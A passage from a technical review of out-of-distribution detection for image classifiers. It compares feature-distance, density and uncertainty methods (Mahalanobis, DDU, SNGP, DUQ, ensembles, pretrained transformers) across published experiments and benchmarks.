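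Balachandran's work began with an implausibly low AUROC of 0.326 on memos. The network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar, which counted as an error. Removing memos from the training data raised the score to 0.911. This kind of mistake could explain some reported failures of distance methods, but not the failure on dogs that Li and colleagues reported, because their network had never trained on dogs. The mistake also seems uncommon in the standard benchmarks. Balachandran's test for it flagged one of 24 dataset pairs, and that pair is just hard, not a case of the mistake.

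### When all the training data are of one kind

The argument is strongest for specialised classifiers. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to distinguish between diseases. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the label discards everything that marks the images as X-rays. In the paper's tests, networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

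Real networks don't compress their inputs as completely as the theorem requires. A useless score would have accepted 95% of the digits, so these networks kept some of the relevant information. Still, 53% is a poor result for images that look nothing like a medical scan.

Features from a network pretrained on varied images had the opposite weakness. A nearest-neighbour detector using them accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore use the pretrained features to reject images from other domains, and the specialised classifier's features to look for new classes among the rest.

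### How far the oracle's limit reaches

The oracle is linear, so its errors do not strictly bound those of other detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector. Suppose a network has one feature, two known classes at −3 and 3, and unfamiliar inputs at 0. No linear score can rank the unfamiliar inputs above both classes, so the oracle's AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly, because it is close to 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for unfamiliar ones. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a linear classifier can usually do much better with that many, so the oracle may still be a fair estimate of the limit, though it does not prove that other detectors can't do better.

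The oracle also uses only the last layer before the logits, whereas Lee and colleagues' original detector and PRISM use several. The cat-dog network's early layers may well respond differently to an aeroplane even if its final features do not.

The cat-dog example also becomes less convincing as the number of classes grows, because telling a thousand classes apart takes many more features than telling two apart. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet networks and found that more accurate ones were generally better at detection, at least when the score was the maximum softmax probability. Above about 75% accuracy, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended heavily on the pretraining data. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD is drawn from, so its pictures were not new to them.

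*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a less favourable pattern across 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained with different recipes. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection first improved with accuracy and then got worse. Although features may be imperfect evidence, detectors based on their geometry or statistics were more stable across recipes than those based on the network's outputs, the usual alternative.

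A detector can have an irreducible error on one set of images and still do well on another. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, tested the Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It accepted 2.1% of wildlife pictures and 37.0% of images from ImageNet-O, a near OOD set. The detector works well for a user who mainly expects wildlife pictures, although the pretraining may again have covered some of the "unfamiliar" classes.

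### Why the usual remedies fall short

Using the network's outputs instead of its features does not avoid the problem, since the logits are computed from the features. It also adds a new problem, because many ImageNet photographs show several known classes at once, which rightly makes the predicted label uncertain. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores barely separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped on textures but gave no consistent gain on the other two sets.

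Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty, including the disagreement within an ensemble, as a general way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to a ResNet's features for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

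This objection is sound for models with a fixed, limited set of weights. SNGP, for example, loses uncertainty as its training set grows, but an exact GP with an RBF kernel stays uncertain far from the data. Separately trained networks can also keep disagreeing, because they may have learned different features. Testing only the last layer can't show whether they do.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for a collection of unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most unfamiliar datasets but not on handwritten digits, which looked little like the collection. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on distorted or differently sourced pictures of the known classes, where the network had learned to assign low confidence to many inputs it should have classified.

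Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then flagged bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the system should flag a shifted input or handle it correctly. A scan from another hospital usually needs a correct diagnosis, so flagging it may do more harm than good. To detect new classes, they favour pretraining on many classes. They favour adding an "anything else" class only where its examples represent what the system will meet. They also call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

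### Modelling the raw inputs instead

If a classifier discards the relevant information, a natural alternative is to model the inputs themselves, as Bishop proposed in 1994. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images. Many such models can compute a probability density, or likelihood, for a new image, which should be low if the image is unfamiliar.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models often give a higher density to images unlike their training data than to new images like it. They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which turns images into simple random noise by reversible steps and so gives an exact density. They report density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for images of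 house numbers. Over the 3,072 numbers in each image, that difference of 1.07 bits means a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times as high. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers.

This can happen even when the model has no faults. Suppose familiar inputs consist of 3,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect model's density then depends only on the sum of their squares, and a smaller sum gives a higher density. For familiar inputs, the sum averages 3,000, with a standard deviation of 77. If unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.8, their sum averages 2,400, and almost all of them get a higher density than the familiar inputs.

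House-number images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower in the three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that fading images towards grey raises their density. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest densities.

An input can have a high density and still be improbable, because probability is density multiplied by volume, and nearly uniform images occupy far less volume than varied ones. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) makes this point about trained models, which give high densities to unfamiliar images but almost never generate them.

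One repair is therefore to flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In the example, a sum of 2,400 is nearly eight standard deviations below the mean for familiar inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) used a test of this kind to detect unfamiliar datasets in several cases where density alone had failed. But an input whose 3,000 numbers all equal 1 has a sum of exactly 3,000 and would pass the test, although no familiar input looks like that. Li and colleagues object more generally that what counts as typical depends on which property is measured.

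The problem persists despite these repairs. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, failed badly at flagging textures and could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies, though it had never trained on them. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats high densities for unfamiliar data as a problem to work around.

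### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

There is a deeper difficulty, which would remain even if a model knew the true density exactly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when the same data are written in different coordinates. If z = f(x) is a reversible transformation of a single number x, then

density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

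where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density. With more dimensions, the factor by which f expands volume takes the place of the slope.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The table gives the density at the same two inputs when they are recorded as x, x², or x⁴.

| Recorded as | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
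|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The first input looks unusual in the top row and the second looks unusual in the bottom row, although the inputs themselves haven't changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change of coordinates produces densities in that order. They also show that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

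Another example uses ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a fairly large region of colour space, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels are packed so tightly in that space that their density equals that of the black ones, so a detector using the true density would not flag them. It would flag only a particular dark grey that most people would not notice.

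Detectors that work on features also depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, Janiak and colleagues' partial normalization loses no information but changes which inputs the Mahalanobis detector flags.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that the choice of coordinates is an assumption about what anomalies look like, and that users should state and justify it. They do not conclude that density is useless. One way to avoid the dependence on coordinates is to divide the density of familiar inputs by that of unfamiliar ones. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But this method requires guessing the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs.

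Li and colleagues show how much the guess about unfamiliar inputs matters. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.86. The best detector flags higher values and reaches 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, that detector would score 0.08, while the density model would still score 0.86. Density is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which side the unfamiliar inputs will fall on.

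### Density models of features

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that scoring inputs by density gives the highest possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space where density is measured. Raw pixel space is a bad choice because real unfamiliar images are far from evenly spread over it. A network's feature space might be better, but checking this requires unfamiliar examples.

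One test of the idea used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, trained on the features of a small ResNet. The table compares the AUROC of the diffusion model's density with that of the nearest-neighbour detector. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Near OOD, density | Near OOD, neighbours | Far OOD, density | Far OOD, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
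| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.932 |

Density was competitive on CIFAR-10 but close to guessing on the near-OOD images for ImageNet-200. The features can't be the whole reason, because the nearest-neighbour method used the same ones. A single Gaussian also beat the diffusion model there, with 0.709 and 0.772, so the diffusion model had probably not learned the features of 200 classes well, as Järve and colleagues also suspect.

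Ding and colleagues had better results with larger pretrained networks. On the vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a diffusion model of the features had an average AUROC of 0.952 over four unfamiliar datasets, and 0.964 when it also used the predicted class. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.960 and the maximum softmax probability 0.894. On a ResNet-50, the diffusion model without class information scored only 0.832, lower than nearest neighbours at 0.897.

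The two groups disagree about whether a more accurate density model detects better. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found that the models that fitted familiar images better were also better detectors. Li and colleagues found the opposite with ResNet-50 features. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian model with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The results can both be right, because if the low-variance directions in a ResNet-50 are mostly noise, a less accurate matrix that gives them less weight will help.

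For networks trained without labels, the choice of network mattered more than the choice of detector. Ding and colleagues tried to flag tumours in tissue images using density models trained only on healthy tissue. The AUROC was 0.894 with features from a network pretrained on tissue images and 0.613 with features from one pretrained on everyday photographs. With the same features, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.884 and 0.608.

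## Whether special training is needed to keep unfamiliar inputs apart

A detector can do well on one network's features and badly on another's, so the network's training matters. Supporters of spectral normalization rely on a mathematical bound to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Others hold that ordinary training is usually enough, especially after pretraining on varied data.

### What the distance bound promises

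The Wide ResNet in most of these tests has 12 residual blocks. If each block's correction stretches distances by at most a factor a, with a below 1, the whole network multiplies any distance by a factor between (1 − a)^12 and (1 + a)^12.

| a | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10^−12 | 2,200 |

Only the setting in the first row roughly preserves distances, and its corrections are so small that the network could learn very little. At a = 0.9, two very different images could have features too close together for any kernel to separate. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better.

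The image networks in these tests don't meet the theorem's condition. Liu and colleagues capped the spectral norm at 6, Hofman and colleagues used the same cap for SNGP in their 2026 benchmark, and Mukhoti and colleagues used 3 for their digit network. The lower bound disappears once a reaches 1. For example, the correction g(x) = −x multiplies distances by 1, yet x + g(x) is zero for every input. The upper bound still holds, but with a = 6 it is 7^12, or about 14 billion. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against collapse in these networks, although their features may still not collapse, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

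The cap is also only a rough guide to how much a layer stretches distances. Liu and colleagues note that their procedure does not precisely control the norm of a convolutional layer, and that batch normalization and dropout can rescale it. They recommend trying caps of 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest one that does not reduce accuracy on familiar images, but this procedure does not check the distances themselves.

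The theorem also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but this Wide ResNet has only 640 features. No continuous mapping into fewer dimensions can keep every pair of possible inputs apart, so some different inputs must have the same features, whatever the cap. In 2022 Liu and colleagues called strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aimed for an approximate version. Real photographs may fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which would leave much less to preserve. Liu and colleagues also cite Smith and colleagues (2021), who concluded that residual networks roughly preserve distances between the low-detail parts of images.

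Some blocks in a standard residual network lose information when they shrink an image, because the shortcut that should carry the input forward uses only the top-left position of each 2 × 2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced this with an average over the patch, so that every position contributes.

### Distances between pixels and distances between meanings

Even a tight bound would preserve distances between pixel values, which can be a poor measure of differences in meaning. Suppose the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image run from 0 to 1. Raising all 3,072 values by 0.1 makes the picture slightly brighter and moves it a distance of 5.5. Changing an 8 × 8 patch by 0.3 per value, which might be enough to turn a cat's face into a dog's, moves it only 4.2. The bound therefore guarantees more separation for the change in brightness than for the change to the patch.

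Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favour meaningful distances by damping noise without erasing real changes. But both bounds depend only on the size of a change, not on whether it is meaningful. Their text experiment avoids this problem because the layer they capped sat on top of BERT, whose features already reflected meaning.

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, also doubt that input distances are worth preserving, since in high dimensions most inputs are about equally far apart. They add that spectral normalization requires a fixed input size, which seriously limits its use in systems that label every pixel of a high-resolution road scene. Their method instead compares features with a set of learned reference points, and extra training terms keep those points apart.

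Accuracy doesn't show whether a network's features have collapsed. Franchi and colleagues trained two small networks, an ordinary one and one with reference points, to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Both were about 99% accurate, but the features of the two groups overlapped in the ordinary network and were much better separated in the other.

### DDU against SNGP and DUQ

DDU and SNGP both use spectral normalization, so comparing them tests whether a kernel layer adds anything once the network has suitable features. Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. The unfamiliar images included Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

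| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU clearly beat SNGP on house numbers but barely beat it on CIFAR-100, the harder test. It also beat softmax entropy on house numbers with three other network designs, though only by 0.010 with a ResNet-50. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network on all three tests and failed to train on CIFAR-100's hundred classes.

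SNGP looked much stronger in its own 2020 paper, with an AUPR of 0.990 on house numbers against 0.781 for an ordinary network. Part of the difference is the metric. The test sets contain 26,032 house-number images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so if Liu and colleagues used all of them, flagging images at random would give an AUPR of 0.72, only slightly below their ordinary network's score. A network with an AUROC of 0.944, like the one in the table, would normally have an AUPR well above 0.9 on the same mix of images. The 2020 baseline was therefore probably unusually weak, which exaggerated SNGP's advantage.

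The choice of score also seems to matter enough to reverse the ranking of SNGP and DDU. Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged softmax probabilities, which ignores the overall level of the logits. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score, which takes that level into account, and reported an AUROC of 0.984, slightly above DDU's 0.979. The comparison is rough because the two papers also differed in their training.

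DDU has a clearer advantage when some familiar inputs are ambiguous. Suppose two of DUQ's class centroids are four length-scales apart. An ambiguous input halfway between them is two length-scales from each, so its best similarity score is 0.14. An unfamiliar input two length-scales from its nearest centroid gets the same score. SNGP's usual output also mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. In the active-learning test with mostly ambiguous digits, DUQ and SNGP both did much worse than DDU, presumably because they kept requesting labels for ambiguous digits.

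Hofman and colleagues used their own implementations to compare all three methods, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The AUROCs are averages over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
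| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU again beat the other single-network methods and roughly matched the ensemble. On ImageNet, it was far worse than the ordinary network at detecting near OOD images. One likely reason is that a separate covariance matrix is hard to estimate for each of a thousand classes. DDU beat softmax entropy when Mukhoti and colleagues used ImageNet-O as the unfamiliar set, but its AUROC was still only 0.594, against 0.507.

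SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four columns, but its settings may be partly to blame. The benchmark used a ridge penalty of 1, where Liu and colleagues used 0.001. If this penalty sets the starting value of the matrix to which SNGP adds its training data, the larger value makes regions full of easy training examples look unfamiliar. The benchmark also scored uncertainty by disagreement among sampled predictions instead of the Dempster–Shafer score. The ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, so spectral normalization applied only during 20 further rounds of training. These results are better evidence that SNGP is sensitive to its settings than that distance preservation can't work.

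### Removing the constraints one at a time

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets without spectral normalization, as well as VGG-16 networks, which have no residual connections. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Wide ResNet | Feature density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
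| Wide ResNet, normalized | Feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| VGG-16 | Feature density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| VGG-16, normalized | Feature density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 |

Scoring inputs by density instead of entropy improved the Wide ResNet's results on all three tests and needed no special training. Adding spectral normalization then raised AUROC by 0.018 on house numbers but by at most 0.005 on the other two tests. Mukhoti and colleagues call its effect minimal, but that understates the gain on house numbers, where the share of image pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order fell from 3.9% to 2.1%.

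The pattern was different for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Spectral normalization left the density score's AUROC on house numbers unchanged at 0.875 but raised it on Tiny ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831. It also raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on house numbers from 0.774 to 0.854. Liu and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets with the maximum softmax probability and found no gain (0.799 without spectral normalization and 0.798 with it). Because the effect is so inconsistent, it probably depends more on details of training than on any general preservation of distance.

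Mukhoti and colleagues give most of the credit to residual connections, which is plausible. An ordinary layer loses the difference between two inputs whenever its weights map both to the same output. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so the difference is lost only if that output cancels it. But VGG-16 differs from a Wide ResNet in many other ways and was less accurate (93.6% against 96.0%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connections. The test on digits and clothing doesn't isolate it either. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.714 with LeNet, 0.890 with VGG-16 and 0.999 with a normalized ResNet-18, but the test included no ResNet-18 without normalization. It does show that feature density doesn't work well with every network, since softmax entropy did better on LeNet, at 0.842.

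The evidence for DUQ's gradient penalty is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared SNGP's GP layer alone with the same layer plus the penalty. The penalty lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.964 to 0.939 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.835 to 0.777 for those trained on CIFAR-100. They had warned in 2020 that the penalty can push a residual block's correction towards zero, so that the block just copies its input.

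### Pretraining as the alternative

Pretraining is another approach to this problem. To recognise thousands of kinds of object, a network must learn features for many differences that a small training set would never make it learn. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on pretrained networks that they fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. One network, DINO, had been pretrained on images without labels, and the others on labelled images from ImageNet-21K. The best earlier AUROC on this pair of datasets was about 0.85.

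| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, smaller | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| ResNet, larger | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Vision transformer, no labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |

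The vision transformer did about as well as the researchers, who scored 0.96 when they sorted the images by eye. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 tests on the same pair, an ordinary network scored 0.795 and SNGP scored 0.798 when trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore made far more difference than distance-preserving training, and it improved even the softmax score.

Pretraining alone was not enough, though. The smaller ResNet had the same pretraining data as the vision transformer and still fell short of the earlier record. Attention can't be the whole explanation either, because MLP-Mixer has no attention layers and nearly matched the transformer. Labels also helped. The transformer whose training stopped early was about as accurate as DINO, which was pretrained without labels, but its AUROC was 0.043 higher.

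The test also favours pretraining, because ImageNet-21K contains pictures of cats, dogs, ships and aeroplanes, which are among CIFAR-10's ten classes. The network had therefore seen these kinds of object during pretraining, although they were missing from the fine-tuning data. When Fort and colleagues gave a simple classifier one example image from each unfamiliar class, the AUROC rose to 0.987, so the features already separated the two datasets almost completely. Kinds of object that were also missing from the pretraining data might be harder to separate.

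Fort and colleagues' result on bacterial DNA is useful because it comes from a different field. They pretrained a transformer without labels, and the AUROC rose from an earlier best of 0.66 to 0.77. SNGP, trained from scratch, reached 0.672 on the same kind of task.

Another option is contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. This resembles the two sides of the distance bound, but the choice of alterations, such as cropping or changing colours, determines which changes the network learns to ignore. Fort and colleagues cite 2020 work by Winkens and colleagues that improved near OOD detection this way. Mukhoti and colleagues agree that contrastive training on very large datasets might give suitable features, but they prefer spectral normalization because few users have access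 to networks trained on that scale or can afford to train them.

That objection has weakened now that pretrained networks are widely available, but 2025 results from Ding and colleagues on tumours and from Yang and colleagues on specialised domains show that the pretraining data must still suit the task. For a small dataset of ordinary photographs, a suitable pretrained network is now a better first choice than spectral normalization. The case for using one is weaker for medical scans or engineering data if no available network was trained on similar data.

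### Why neural collapse is not the same as feature collapse

In Ren and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning a pretrained transformer greatly improved the Mahalanobis detector, even though fine-tuning draws the features of each class together and so might be expected to undo the benefit of pretraining. The detector can improve because tightening the clusters of familiar inputs (neural collapse) need not place unfamiliar inputs among them (feature collapse).

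Suppose a network has one feature, with class means at −3 and 3, and maps an unfamiliar input to −1. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, the input is two standard deviations from the nearest mean and could be mistaken for a familiar one. If neural collapse shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, the same input is 20 standard deviations away. But tighter classes don't help if the network maps the unfamiliar input to −3, because it is then exactly at a class mean.

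Fort and colleagues plotted two-dimensional projections of features for two familiar classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one unfamiliar class, cars. In a small ResNet trained from scratch, the three classes overlapped and the cars had low Mahalanobis distances. In a fine-tuned transformer, each familiar class formed a compact cluster and the cars were far from both.

Spectral normalization doesn't seem to prevent neural collapse, since DUE could represent 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten inducing points. Preventing collapse wouldn't always be desirable either, as the example with the two class means shows. Strong collapse does remove differences within a class, though. A network that gives every dog nearly the same features may be good at flagging aeroplanes, but those features would be little use for telling breeds apart.

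## How the methods compare on detection benchmarks

Many of the figures so far come from papers introducing a method, and the method's developers chose the tests. Benchmarks compare many detectors on the same networks and images. The results still depend heavily on which images are used, so a detector near the top of one benchmark can be near the bottom of another.

### Building a benchmark

The usual procedure is as follows:

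1. Choose a familiar dataset, such as ImageNet, and train one or more networks on it.
2. Choose several unfamiliar datasets whose classes are not among the training classes.
3. Fit each detector and choose its settings using familiar data only.
4. Score the familiar test images and the unfamiliar ones, after resizing both in the same way.
5. Calculate the AUROC or FPR@95 for each unfamiliar dataset, then average over datasets and over repeated training runs.

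OpenOOD, first released in 2022, made this procedure standard for images. It sorts the unfamiliar datasets into near and far groups and reports an average for each. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, it showed that the best detector varied across benchmarks.

Some detectors do better on near-OOD sets and others on far-OOD sets. Almost any difference from the training data can reveal a far-OOD image, but a near-OOD image may differ only in details that the logits already measure and that irrelevant variation can obscure in a distance.

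Contaminated test sets can also change which method scores best. Several older test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images for ImageNet included photographs that showed one of its thousand classes. If 20% of the images were like this, a perfect detector would treat them as familiar and rate them as more uncertain than the real familiar images only about half the time, so its AUROC would be 0.90. A worse detector that flagged every image in the test set because of its photographic style would score 1.

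Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein released NINCO in 2023 to fix this. Hofman and colleagues report that its makers inspected each of the 5,879 photographs and also released 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older test sets.

Hofman and colleagues use NINCO and SSB-hard as near OOD sets for ImageNet, and Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, as far OOD sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from the ImageNet-21K classes that are easiest to confuse with ImageNet's own. The table gives AUROCs for three methods, all using a ResNet-50. The second method applies the Laplace approximation, which SNGP also uses, to an ordinary trained network, then samples networks from the resulting distribution and scores uncertainty by how much they disagree.

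| Method | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.799 |
| SNGP | 0.683 | 0.822 | 0.752 | 0.781 |

NINCO is classed as near OOD, but it was easier than both far sets for all three methods, and for seven of the eight methods with separate figures for each set. The "near OOD" average for ImageNet therefore combines a hard test with a fairly easy one.

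### The *probly* results on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on OOD detection and on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer the inputs it is least sure about. For selective prediction, they rank the familiar test images by uncertainty, reject a growing share of them, and average the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A classifier that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 if it rejects images at random and 0.98 if it rejects all its wrong answers first.

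The table includes two methods not yet described. PostNet (Posterior Network) compresses the features to a few numbers (16 in the ImageNet tests) and, during training, learns a density over those numbers for each class. It treats a low density under every class as a lack of evidence. The credal wrapper takes an existing ensemble and records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. Its uncertainty score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that those ranges allow.

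| Method | Selective prediction | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

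The single network is hard to beat at selective prediction. DDU matches it because DDU uses softmax entropy rather than feature density as its score for this task. The differences are even smaller on CIFAR-10, where results range from 0.989 for PostNet to 0.997 for the ensemble, with DUQ at 0.992 and the single network at 0.993. DUQ has no ImageNet results.

Ensembles do well at OOD detection, but the Laplace approximation matches them with one network. The credal wrapper outperforms the plain ensemble using the same ten trained networks, so part of the difference between methods comes from how they turn the networks' disagreement into a score. On CIFAR-10, the credal wrapper reached an AUROC of 0.918 on near-OOD images and 0.952 on far-OOD images, ahead of both the plain ensemble and DDU.

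An ensemble's members need different features for their disagreement to be useful. Hofman and colleagues also tested an ensemble that needs less compute because it shares one network and trains only ten separate last layers. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.502 for near OOD images and 0.498 for far ones, about the same as random guessing. The ten layers probably end up almost identical because they are trained on the same features.

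SNGP's result depends heavily on how the benchmark scores disagreement. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 predictions from SNGP's last layer and used an entropy-based measure. When they switched to a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class, SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563, and the deep ensemble's from 0.901 to 0.799. The second measure is zero whenever all the predictions have the same most likely class, which they usually do.

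PostNet, like DDU, estimates density in the features, and it was the worst of these methods on ImageNet. It did much better on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.837 on near OOD images and 0.887 on far ones. Its sixteen features may be too few to separate ImageNet's thousand classes. The poor results for PostNet and SNGP don't show how well distance-based methods work in general, because the comparison includes no Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector on an ordinary network.

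### Active learning

Hofman and colleagues also tested how well the methods choose which examples to label next. The CIFAR-10 test started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Two other tests used tabular data, one set describing capital letters and the other synthetic. The figures below are accuracies averaged over all rounds. The first two rows show the single network with random selection and with margin sampling, which picks the examples whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. In the remaining rows, each method selects examples by its epistemic uncertainty.

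| Method | Letters | Synthetic records | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| DDU | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| DUQ | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 0.286 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| PostNet | 0.880 | 0.390 | 0.795 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |

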